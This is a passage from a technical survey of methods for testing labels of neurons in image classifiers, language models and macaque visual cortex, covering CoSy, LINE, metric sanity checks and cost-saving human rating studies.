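CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, at least when the label names something easy to depict. The checks are less informative about hidden units, whose labels may be harder to depict, and they did not include labels that were nearly right.

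### How CoSy ranked the methods

Kopf and colleagues compared three labelling methods on 50 units near the end of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC, followed by the average mean activation difference:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
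| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places) | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50 (Places) | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

INVERT had the highest AUC on four of the six networks, but it chooses its labels by AUC, which may give it an advantage. CLIP-Dissect had the highest mean activation difference on five. MILAN's scores were close to chance, and its labels included "nothing", "similar patterns" and "white areas".

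Kopf and colleagues argue that a label too abstract to depict in an image is also a poor explanation, since people should be able to understand an explanation. That is fair for the label "nothing", but less so for MILAN's "white areas", which people easily understand and which may be exactly what an early unit responds to. In ResNet-18, scores generally fell towards the early layers for every method tested. CoSy cannot show how much of this fall comes from bad labels rather than bad generated images.

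The list of candidate words also affects the scores. Kopf and colleagues added the names of the dataset's classes to CLIP-Dissect's usual list of 20,000 words. When Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the test without the class names, CLIP-Dissect's AUC on the ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.87 instead of 0.95, although some of the difference could come from testing different units.

### LINE: searching for a label with a higher score

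LINE uses much the same procedure to find a label. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts and asks a language model to think of one that will score higher:

1. Average the unit's responses to 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Put the five classes with the highest averages on the scoreboard, along with five random ones, and score all ten again on generated images.
2. Give the scoreboard to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, which proposes a new concept of one to three words.
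3. Have SDXL draw five images of the concept, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. Add the concept to the scoreboard, with the unit's average response to the five images as its score.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, ask the language model for one concept that sums up the top three, and score it in the same way.

The concept with the highest score becomes the label, so the summary is chosen only if its images activate the unit more than the images of any narrower concept do.

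For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on Places, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the second round, the language model proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third, it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and finished with the highest score. Most of the later proposals were variations on weights and bars, and three of the ten rounds repeated concepts from the initial scoreboard. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

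The search found a better label than any ImageNet class, but "weightlifting" does not explain why the unit also responds to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can get stuck on the highest-scoring idea and miss the other concepts a polysemantic unit responds to. LINE may also fail if none of the starting concepts is close to what the unit responds to.

### High scores on generated images, low correlations on photographs

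On the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.97 in CoSy. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used the labels and SigLIP to simulate the units' responses to ordinary photographs, and the average correlation with the real responses was only 0.081. (The paper's table gives correlations in units of 0.1, so this figure appears there as 0.81.)

The table below compares LINE with the other methods, and with a version that skips the ten rounds and takes the best concept on the initial scoreboard. The correlations are on the ordinary scale:

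| Network and measure | LINE | LINE, no rounds | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), AUC | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), correlation | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 (Places), AUC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 (Places), correlation | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
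| Average of six networks, AUC | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Average of six networks, correlation | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

A correlation of 0.081 means that the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a unit's responses. The simulation method may partly explain why the figure is so low. In Oikarinen and Weng's version of the simulation, CLIP-Dissect had a correlation of 0.19 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 0.033 here. They converted SigLIP's scores into probabilities, while Zaigrajew and colleagues appear to have used the scores directly. Comparisons between the methods are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

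LINE has the highest average correlation across the six networks, but a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two vision transformers. On the other four networks, all ResNets, the average correlation is 0.058 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.056 for LINE, while the average AUC is 0.83 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.95 for LINE. Two methods can therefore predict responses to photographs about equally well and still score very differently on generated images.

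### The overlap between LINE and CoSy

LINE searches for labels whose generated images activate the unit strongly, and CoSy gives high scores to those same labels. Both also used SDXL in the main experiments. A high CoSy score for LINE therefore partly shows that LINE's search worked, and is weaker evidence that the label describes the unit well.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether LINE benefited from using the same image generator as CoSy. They ran LINE with FLUX.1 while CoSy kept using SDXL. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the other methods, and its correlation on photographs hardly changed, so the shared generator explains only a little of LINE's lead. A larger overlap between LINE and CoSy remains, because LINE still searches for concepts whose pictures produce strong responses, and CoSy gives such concepts high scores.

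Adding the ten rounds raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but the average correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. On three of the six networks, the correlation was higher without them. The search clearly finds labels that score higher in CoSy, but there is little sign that they predict responses to ordinary photographs better.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels on real photographs. They chose photographs from Places that strongly activated a unit and matched its label, then had an image-editing model remove the labelled object. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding unit's response fell almost to zero. These cases are convincing because they start from real photographs and the response changed as we would expect if the label were correct.

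However, the editing model's output often needed checking, because the model sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the picture. Some edited images also had a different resolution, which could lower the unit's response by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues present individual examples, including failures, rather than an average for all units. Removing an unrelated object from each photograph would help rule out the effects of editing, and comparing pairs of images that differ in a single attribute is a more controlled form of the same idea. But even a perfect removal would show only that the volcano matters in that photograph, and the unit might respond just as strongly to bonfires.

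### Why black cats cannot stand for all cats

Tests on generated images favour labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to all cats but is labelled "black cat". A text-to-image model will draw only black cats from this label, and every picture will activate the unit.

Suppose a unit responds equally to every cat, real or generated, and not at all to anything else. The control set has 1,000 photographs, of which ten show cats and two of those cats are black. Each generated image of a black cat activates the unit more than the 990 photographs without cats do, and as much as the other ten. With ties counted as half, the AUC for the label "black cat" is 995/1,000, or 0.995. The label "cat" gets the same AUC and the same mean activation difference. On the control photographs, the correlation between the unit's activation and the label is 1 for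 "cat" but 0.45 for "black cat".

Eight of the control photographs show cats of other colours that activate the unit, which is evidence against the label "black cat". CoSy cannot use this evidence because it never checks what each control photograph shows. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the same problem affects any test that relies on the prompts to identify which images contain the concept. They include the tests used for MAIA and CoSy in this group and advise against relying on such tests alone.

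Labels that are too broad do get lower scores. If the label were "animal", most of the generated pictures would show dogs, birds and other animals that do not activate the unit. The usual test with human raters has the opposite weakness, because it does not detect overly broad labels. A label that passes both tests has more support than one that passes only one, but each test uses only part of the evidence that a full set of labelled photographs would provide.

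LINE can make the problem worse because it searches for the label with the strongest average response. If a dog unit responds most strongly to spaniels, "spaniel" will score higher than "dog". The summary step proposes a broader concept, but that concept is chosen only if it produces a stronger response than the narrower ones. In an experiment with 20 rounds instead of ten, the summary step supplied only about 4% of the final labels.

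When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the three highest-scoring concepts with "and", the average correlation on the ImageNet ResNet-18 rose from 0.057 to 0.097, so the single-concept labels had evidently left out useful information. The team did not make this their main method because the longer labels could be complicated or consist of synonyms.

### Testing both ends of a neuron's range

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested descriptions of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, using low responses as well as high ones. They studied area V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, and area V4, where they respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. They used "digital twins", artificial networks trained on recordings to predict each neuron's responses, instead of showing the monkeys new images. They kept only the neurons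 whose responses the networks predicted well, 438 in V1 and 205 in V4.

The digital twins predicted each neuron's responses to 1.2 million ImageNet images. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions of the 15 images with the highest responses and, for neurons active enough to show suppression, the 15 with the lowest. It then used these captions to write one description of what activates the neuron and another of what suppresses it. Imagen 4.0 generated images from each description.

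Language models are poor at specifying the exact position and angle of a feature, so Lad and colleagues also rotated, resized and shifted the generated images to find the most extreme response. As a control, they adjusted random images in the same way. The table shows how often the best image for a neuron passed each threshold:

| Area | Activation: above the 95th percentile | Random images | Suppression: below the 5th percentile | Random images |
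|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The suppression figures cover 166 neurons in V4 and 343 in V1. The remaining neurons are inactive for most images, so a low response gives little information about them.

The large differences from random images are good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the neurons. But the 95th percentile is a fairly low threshold, since about 60,000 of the 1.2 million ImageNet images also exceed it. A neuron counts as a success if just one of its images exceeds the threshold, so the other images from the same description may do worse. At the 99th percentile, the figure for activation in V4 is still 84.4%, compared with zero for random images.

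The percentages do not measure responses in living monkeys either. Lad and colleagues also warn that the captioning model, the image generator and the digital twins may all work especially well on images like those in ImageNet, which could make the descriptions look more accurate than they are.

The suppression test helps rule out the possibility that generated images activate many neurons in the activation test simply because they are unusually sharp or glossy. In V4, images from the same generator produced very low responses when they were made from the suppression descriptions, so the content of the descriptions must matter. A suppression description also lets a reader predict which images will reduce a neuron's activity, which a label based only on the strongest responses does not.

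Both descriptions can pass the test and still be too narrow. If "black cats" passed as what activates a neuron and "brick walls" as what suppresses it, the test would not show how the neuron responds to ginger cats. Lad and colleagues are also unsure why suppression worked less well in V1. Perhaps many different kinds of image suppress a V1 neuron, or perhaps words and image generators are too imprecise for features such as the exact angle of an edge.

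To apply the suppression test to an image classifier, a researcher would often need to record a unit's total before the network replaces negative values with zero, because afterward an image that suppresses the unit and an irrelevant image both give a response of zero.

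## Sanity checks on 18 measures of label quality

The results for LINE showed that which labelling method looks best can depend on the test. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether each of 18 measures of label quality gives a lower score when a correct label is made far too narrow or far too broad. Only five reliably do. The measures that fail include recall, AUC and the sampled correlation score that OpenAI introduced for neurons in language models.

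### Different tests, the same two vectors

A rater judging ten photographs and a program comparing pixel masks seem to be doing very different things, but both tests combine an activation vector a and a concept vector c into a score. In the rater's case, a is 1 for every strongly activating image and 0 for the rest, and c is 1 for every image in which most raters see the concept. The result is

recall = Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ aᵢ

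Images that do not strongly activate the unit have a = 0, so their entries in c make no difference.

Simulation fits the same pattern, with the predicted responses as the concept vector. GPT-4 predicted a neuron's response to each token of a text in OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023).

Oikarinen and colleagues call this common form NeuronEval. Tests of this form differ in the measure, the source of the concept vector, the granularity (one entry per image, pixel or token), and the images or texts in the probing dataset.

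| Test | Measure | Source of concept vector | One entry per | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of top-activating images | roughly recall | people | image | usually validation images |
| Network Dissection | IoU | hand-made annotations | pixel | Broden |
| INVERT | AUC (positives contain the concept) | class labels | image | ImageNet validation images |
| CoSy | the same AUC, and mean activation difference | the prompts | image | generated and validation images |
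| Simulation in Linear Explanations | correlation | SigLIP | image | validation images |
| Simulation by Bills and colleagues | correlation on selected texts | GPT-4 | token | training texts |

Separating the four choices lets researchers test one while holding the others fixed. The framework does not cover MILAN's comparison with the annotators' sentences, because that test compares two texts and never uses the unit's responses. It also does not cover tests of output-based descriptions, a gap that Oikarinen and colleagues consider perhaps its most significant limitation.

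### Deleting half of the positives, or doubling them

Both tests take a correct label for a unit and damage the label's concept vector. In the missing-labels test, each image that contains the concept has a 50% chance of having its 1 changed to a 0. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test gives a 1 to randomly chosen images without the concept until the number of 1s has about doubled. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. The unit's activations stay the same, so a sound measure should give the damaged label a lower score in both tests.

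The approach follows *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. That paper replaced a network's weights with random ones and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passes if that share is above 90% in both tests. They used eight groups of real units, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, units trained to detect features of birds such as wing colour, and output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. They also simulated units that match a concept perfectly, for concepts that appear in anywhere from half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

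Several of the measures need a definition:

- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always put labels in the same order.
- **Cosine similarity** is the sum of the products of the two vectors' entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Subtracting each vector's average first turns it into correlation.
- **AUPRC** is the area under the precision–recall curve. It ranks the images by the concept vector and goes down the list, recording the precision so far each time it reaches a strongly activating image. AUPRC is the average of these precisions. If the first and third images on the list are the only two that activate the unit, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and AUPRC is 0.83.
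- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the accuracies for two separate groups of images.
- **Spearman correlation** is the correlation between the ranks of the entries instead of their values.

The percentages below are averages over the eight groups of real units:

| Measure | Score fell with half the positives | Score fell with twice the positives | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | neither |
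| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | neither |
| AUPRC (positives activate the unit) | 96% | 99% | neither |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | neither |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | neither |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | broad labels |
| Balanced accuracy (active and inactive images) | 99% | 54% | broad labels |
| AUC (positives activate the unit) | 95% | 59% | broad labels |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | broad labels |
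| Precision | 46% | 100% | narrow labels |
| Balanced accuracy (images with and without the concept) | 64% | 100% | narrow labels |
| AUC (positives contain the concept) | 53% | 100% | narrow labels |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | narrow labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | both |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | both |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | both |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | depends on settings |
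| AUPRC (positives contain the concept) | 99% | 96% | unclear |

The last measure passes on real units but fails on simulated ones whose concept appears in half of all inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues believe that WPMI fails the extra-labels test when its penalty on common labels is too weak.

Some measures that pass on average fall short in one setting. Oikarinen and colleagues' project page describes the rule as 90% in each setting, which only correlation and cosine similarity meet. For the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, deleting half of the positives lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units, and AUPRC for 84%.

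For IoU, the likely cause is the cut-off for a strong response. Suppose 100 images contain the concept but only five of them pass the cut-off, so IoU is 5/100, or 0.05. After the deletion, 50 positives remain. If three of the five active images are among them, IoU rises to 3/52, or 0.058. If only two are, it falls to 2/53, or 0.038. With a cut-off this strict, IoU behaves much like precision and is about as likely to rise as to fall.

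### Ten images in 10,000

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose that ten images in a probing dataset of 10,000 show poodles, and that a unit's response is 1 to those ten and 0 to the rest. The label "poodle" is perfect, and every measure gives it a score of 1. The table shows the scores after exactly half of the positives disappear, and after ten other images join them:

| Measure | 5 positives | 20 positives |
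|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC (positives activate the unit) | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| AUC (positives contain the concept) | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUPRC (positives activate the unit) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With 20 positives, the label is wrong about ten images and right about the other 9,990, so accuracy is 0.999. Almost all of that score comes from images that neither show a poodle nor activate the unit. IoU leaves those images out and is 0.5, because ten of the 20 images that have the label or activate the unit do both.

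Correlation does use all 10,000 images. The average product of the two vectors is 0.001 and their averages are 0.001 and 0.002, so the numerator is 0.000998. The standard deviations are 0.0316 and 0.0447, and dividing the numerator by their product gives a correlation of 0.71. The empty images make the numerator small, but they also make both standard deviations small, so the error still lowers the correlation.

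Accuracy would work better for a common concept. If 4,000 of the 10,000 images showed poodles, doubling the positive labels would lower accuracy to 0.6. In general, doubling the positive labels of an ideal unit lowers accuracy by the share of images that contain the concept, while IoU always falls by half. Each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the validation images, and SAE latents often activate even more rarely, so accuracy would barely fall. On the bird dataset, where every concept appears in at least 5% of the images, more of the measures passed.

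The formulas also help answer the objection that the pass rule's threshold of 0.001 is arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.0001, the version of balanced accuracy that favours broad labels would have passed both tests on the output neurons of an ImageNet vision transformer. But its drop keeps shrinking as concepts get rarer, so it would fail even this threshold on rarer concepts, while IoU's drop does not shrink in this way.

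Errors in real labels are also systematic, since a label that is too broad for poodles will usually cover other dogs rather than random images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, replacing each ImageNet class with the next category up and each broader category with its largest subclass. Some percentages changed considerably, but no measure crossed 90%.

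### Why top-activating images reward broad labels

Suppose the ten extra positives in the poodle example are other dogs, so the broader label is "dog". Raters who see only the top-activating images will accept it, just as they would accept "animal" for the pet unit. A broader label fits every image that the narrower one fits, and possibly more, so broadening a label cannot lower recall. If a researcher used these ratings to choose among candidate labels, a broad label would always score at least as well as any narrower label it includes.

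Adding random inputs to a test may not remove its bias towards high activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions of the simulation test by Bills and colleagues. One used five random texts, and the other combined five random texts with five that strongly activated the neuron. The second version gives less variable scores but still has this bias. Strongly activating texts are useful, though, because five random texts will often contain nothing that activates a rare unit, and correlation is undefined when the activations never vary.

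Five random inputs are far too few to show that a label is too broad. In the poodle example, the chance that five random images include one of the ten other dogs is about 0.5%. In nearly all other samples, "dog" and "poodle" both have a correlation of 1 with the unit's responses. Oikarinen and colleagues used larger samples of 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. For a simulated concept that appears in one of every 1,000 inputs, doubling the number of inputs marked as containing it lowered the score in only 2.7% of runs, while correlation on the full dataset fell in every run.

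The same problem had already appeared in language models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The label will usually get a perfect score because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random texts. They also examined 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI test. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that each label covered, and collected texts that activated each neuron.

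On these inputs, the labels averaged a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence. The F1 scores correlated at about −0.1 with the original scores, so among these 300 neurons a higher original score did not mean a better label. The low recall shows that many labels were also too narrow, a fault that top-and-random sampling is better at detecting. Still, random pairings of neurons and labels had an F1 of zero, so the labels did contain information about their neurons.

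Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a test can oversample strongly activating inputs and still pass the sanity checks, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

### Units whose concept is known

The second comparison uses units with a known concept, such as output neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every combination of unit and candidate label, more than a million pairs, and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. They summarised each measure's result as an AUPRC, this time with the correct pairs as positives. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give almost 0 because nearly all pairs are incorrect.

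The table gives the average over ten settings, then the results for two settings that use the same ImageNet vision transformer. The first has only the 1,000 classes, and the second adds 400 broader categories, both as units and as candidate labels.

| Measure | Average of ten settings | 1,000 classes | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
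| AUPRC (positives activate the unit) | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC (positives activate the unit) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The averages mostly agree with the sanity checks, but precision is only 0.01 behind IoU even though it fails the missing-labels test. The best measure became one of the worst with top-and-random sampling.

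The last two columns are more informative. When every candidate is a single ImageNet class, almost any measure can identify the correct one, because the wrong labels share no images with it. When both "dog" and "poodle" are candidates, recall is nearly useless, since both labels can have perfect recall for the poodle unit. Tests of labelling methods on output neurons are also too easy if the only candidates are the classes. CLIP-Dissect's 95% success rate came from a test of this kind, so it is little evidence of whether the method can choose between a narrow label and a broad one.

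AUPRC came first and correlation second in the three settings where SigLIP supplied the concept vector instead of human annotations. With the broader categories included, AUPRC scored 0.75 and correlation 0.70. Three settings are few, but the result matters for methods that rely on image–text models. AUPRC uses only the order of the concept scores, so it may be less affected when SigLIP's probabilities are too high or too low overall.

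Oikarinen and colleagues link AUPRC's good results to its design for rare positives. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common belief that AUPRC is generally better than AUC when positives are rare. They show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. Their argument concerns comparisons between classifiers and does not change the poodle result, where AUPRC halves and AUC hardly moves. But it is a reason for caution when comparing AUPRC between units, because even a random label's AUPRC is about equal to the share of images that activate the unit.

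### Cosine similarity and the average activation

Cosine similarity has passed every test so far, but Oikarinen and colleagues advise using correlation instead. Suppose the poodle unit's response is 2 to poodles and 1 to everything else, rather than 1 and 0. The next layer can cancel the added 1, so the network can work exactly as before. The correlation for "poodle" is still 1, but its cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.06, while a label that applies to every image, such as "photograph", gets a cosine similarity of 0.9995.

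Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on a network with a layer of units trained to detect features of birds. After they added 1 to every activation, cosine similarity's score in the known-concept comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures' scores did not change. (The cosine similarity figures come from their table. Their text gives 0.99 and 0.01.)

### What a passing measure can still miss

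Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is necessary for a reliable measure but not sufficient. The tests only make a correct label narrower or broader. They do not include labels that are both too narrow and too broad, such as "wooden furniture" for a unit that responds to chairs of any material.

The evidence is also weaker for hidden units, since the known-concept comparison covers mainly output neurons and other units trained to match a concept. The sanity checks do include hidden neurons from two ResNets, but nobody knows their correct labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the class or broader category with the highest IoU. That label could still be a poor description, in which case the test shows only that a measure scores a poor label above a damaged version of it. The simulated units better support extending the results to hidden units, because the effect of rarity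 follows from the formulas and does not depend on the kind of unit.

A good measure cannot make up for badly chosen inputs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents of two language models by simulation, using correlation. When they drew a new random set of example texts, the latents' scores showed essentially no agreement with the earlier ones. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from stable differences between latents, was −0.02 for one model and −0.05 for the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Rewording the labels changed the scores much less, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.93.

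The way researchers assemble the inputs can reveal which ones activate a unit strongly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release. For each neuron, the files list the five texts with the strongest activations first. A rule that used only this order, not the label, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, so its score is probably somewhat too high. The comparison is about how high the scores are, and Chen did not find that published rankings of units were wrong.

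Another kind of sanity check keeps the measure but replaces the unit with one that should have no meaningful label. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similarly close scores when the language model itself has random weights. A label can accurately describe when a unit activates, and so achieve a high correlation, even if the unit reflects nothing the network has learned.

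### Combining two cheap measures

The main obstacle to using a measure that passes is the number of images that need labels. Recall for the poodle unit requires ratings of ten images, while correlation requires a concept vector covering all 10,000, most of which contain nothing relevant.

One way to save effort is to combine two measures that err in opposite directions. F1 already does this with recall and precision. Oikarinen and colleagues tried the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC, which is

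2 × AUC₁ × AUC₂ / (AUC₁ + AUC₂)

For the poodle unit, this gives about 0.86 whether half of the positives are removed or their number is doubled. The combination passed both tests on simulated units at every level of rarity, but it fell just short of 90% in the missing-labels test on hidden neurons of a ResNet-50. Combining recall with the AUC that favours broad labels did not work, because neither measure corrects the other's error.

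Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that raters could estimate recall from the top-activating images, and that precision could be estimated from generated images. Each estimate would capture what the other misses, and the two together would take far less work than labelling the whole dataset. As of 2025, they knew of no study with human raters that had used a measure passing both tests.

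## What human raters find when they check more than the top images

The same group has since run such a study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026). They asked people to check labels from five methods on images from the whole range of activations, and scored each label by correlation. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged only about 0.15. To get these scores, they had to deal with the cost of rating so many images and with the raters' mistakes.

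### Choosing 180 images out of 50,000

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 images at a time and ticked the images that contained the concept. Each set of 15 cost $0.06, or $0.004 per image. The probing dataset was ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so having three people rate every image would cost $600 per label. Rating five labels for each of 200 neurons would cost $600,000.

Random sampling is cheaper but works badly for rare concepts. In the earlier example, where ten of 10,000 images show poodles, a random sample of 180 images has only a 17% chance of including at least one poodle. Without a poodle, the correlation is undefined.

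The ten poodle images also supply 99.9% of the score. The correlation is the average product of the two vectors' entries after each vector is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This product is 999 for each poodle image and 0.001 for every other image.

Importance sampling takes advantage of this. Researchers draw the influential images more often, then give them less weight in the calculation to compensate. The estimate varies least when the chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of its product. But nobody knows the products before the raters have done their work, so Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to guess which images contain the concept. They drew images with probability

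q(x) = 0.8·g(x) + 0.2·p(x)

where g(x) is proportional to the size of the product according to SigLIP's guess, and p(x) is 1/50,000, the chance under random sampling. Each image then gets the weight p(x)/q(x). If the formula makes an image 100 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling, its weight is 0.01. An image that SigLIP considers irrelevant can still come up through the random part, with a weight of 5. About 36 of the 180 images come from that part, which gives people a chance to find examples that SigLIP missed.

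Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. They tested this on 2,048 neurons, with samples of 180 images and no rater errors. Where SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, the average error was 9% of the true correlation, compared with 68% for random sampling. Where SigLIP did little better than guessing, both errors were about 27%. Sampling by the unit's activation alone also did much better than random sampling, though not as well as the full method.

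### Raters who are wrong 23% of the time

To measure the raters' errors, Oikarinen and colleagues collected nine ratings for each of 600 images for ten ResNet-50 neurons and compared them with ImageNet's class labels. About 23% of the ratings were wrong.

Errors at this rate can hide a perfect label. Suppose that raters check all 10,000 images for "poodle" and make independent mistakes 23% of the time:

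| Raters per image | Poodles marked correctly | Other images marked as poodles | Correlation for the perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 of 10 | 2,298 | 0.04 |
| 3, majority vote | 8.7 of 10 | 1,342 | 0.07 |
| 9, majority vote | 9.7 of 10 | 349 | 0.16 |

The example is pessimistic, since real raters probably make fewer mistakes on photographs unrelated to dogs. But importance sampling doesn't remove the problem. In a sample of 180, one false tick on an image with a weight of 5 has the same effect as adding the concept to about 1,400 of the 50,000 images.

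Majority voting treats two ticks out of three as a yes, however rare the concept is. Bayes' rule also considers how likely the concept was before anyone rated the image. If the prior probability is π, each rater errs with probability η, and k out of m raters tick the image, the probability that the concept is present is

P = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

with A = (1 − η)ᵏ·ηᵐ⁻ᵏ and B = ηᵏ·(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. A is the probability of these ratings if the concept is present, and B is their probability if it is absent.

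For a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, two ticks out of three give A = 0.136 and B = 0.041, so the concept has only a 15% chance of being present. Three ticks raise this to 66%. Using these probabilities as the concept vector in the poodle example gives a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a majority vote and a correct value of 1.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior. If SigLIP estimates a 60% chance that an image contains the concept, ticks from two of three raters raise it to 83%. If the estimate is 0.1%, ticks from all three raise it only to about 4%. This removes most of the false ticks, but a low SigLIP estimate can also outweigh the agreement of all three raters.

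With 180 images and three raters, they expected the average error to be about 25% of the true correlation when using the fixed prior and 20% when using SigLIP's. They estimate that importance sampling and Bayes' rule together cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 40.

SigLIP alone was as accurate as about 800 human ratings per label with the fixed prior. The main study collected 540, so by this estimate SigLIP alone would have been more accurate than the human ratings alone. But the estimate comes from the ten neurons scored against ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well. SigLIP could do worse on the vaguer labels that some methods give to hidden units.

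### How the five methods scored

The study covered 100 random neurons from the end of a ResNet-50 and 100 from the last block of a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. Five methods each labeled every neuron, for 1,000 labels at a total cost of $2,160. Oikarinen and colleagues first selected the methods with a SigLIP simulation, which ruled out Network Dissection and MILAN. They limited Linear Explanations and INVERT to one concept per neuron so that people had only one thing to judge.

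The table gives the average correlations. "Raters only" uses the fixed prior of 5%. The last column also includes the results of majority voting:

| Method | ResNet-50, raters only | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, raters only | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.149 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.115 |
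| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
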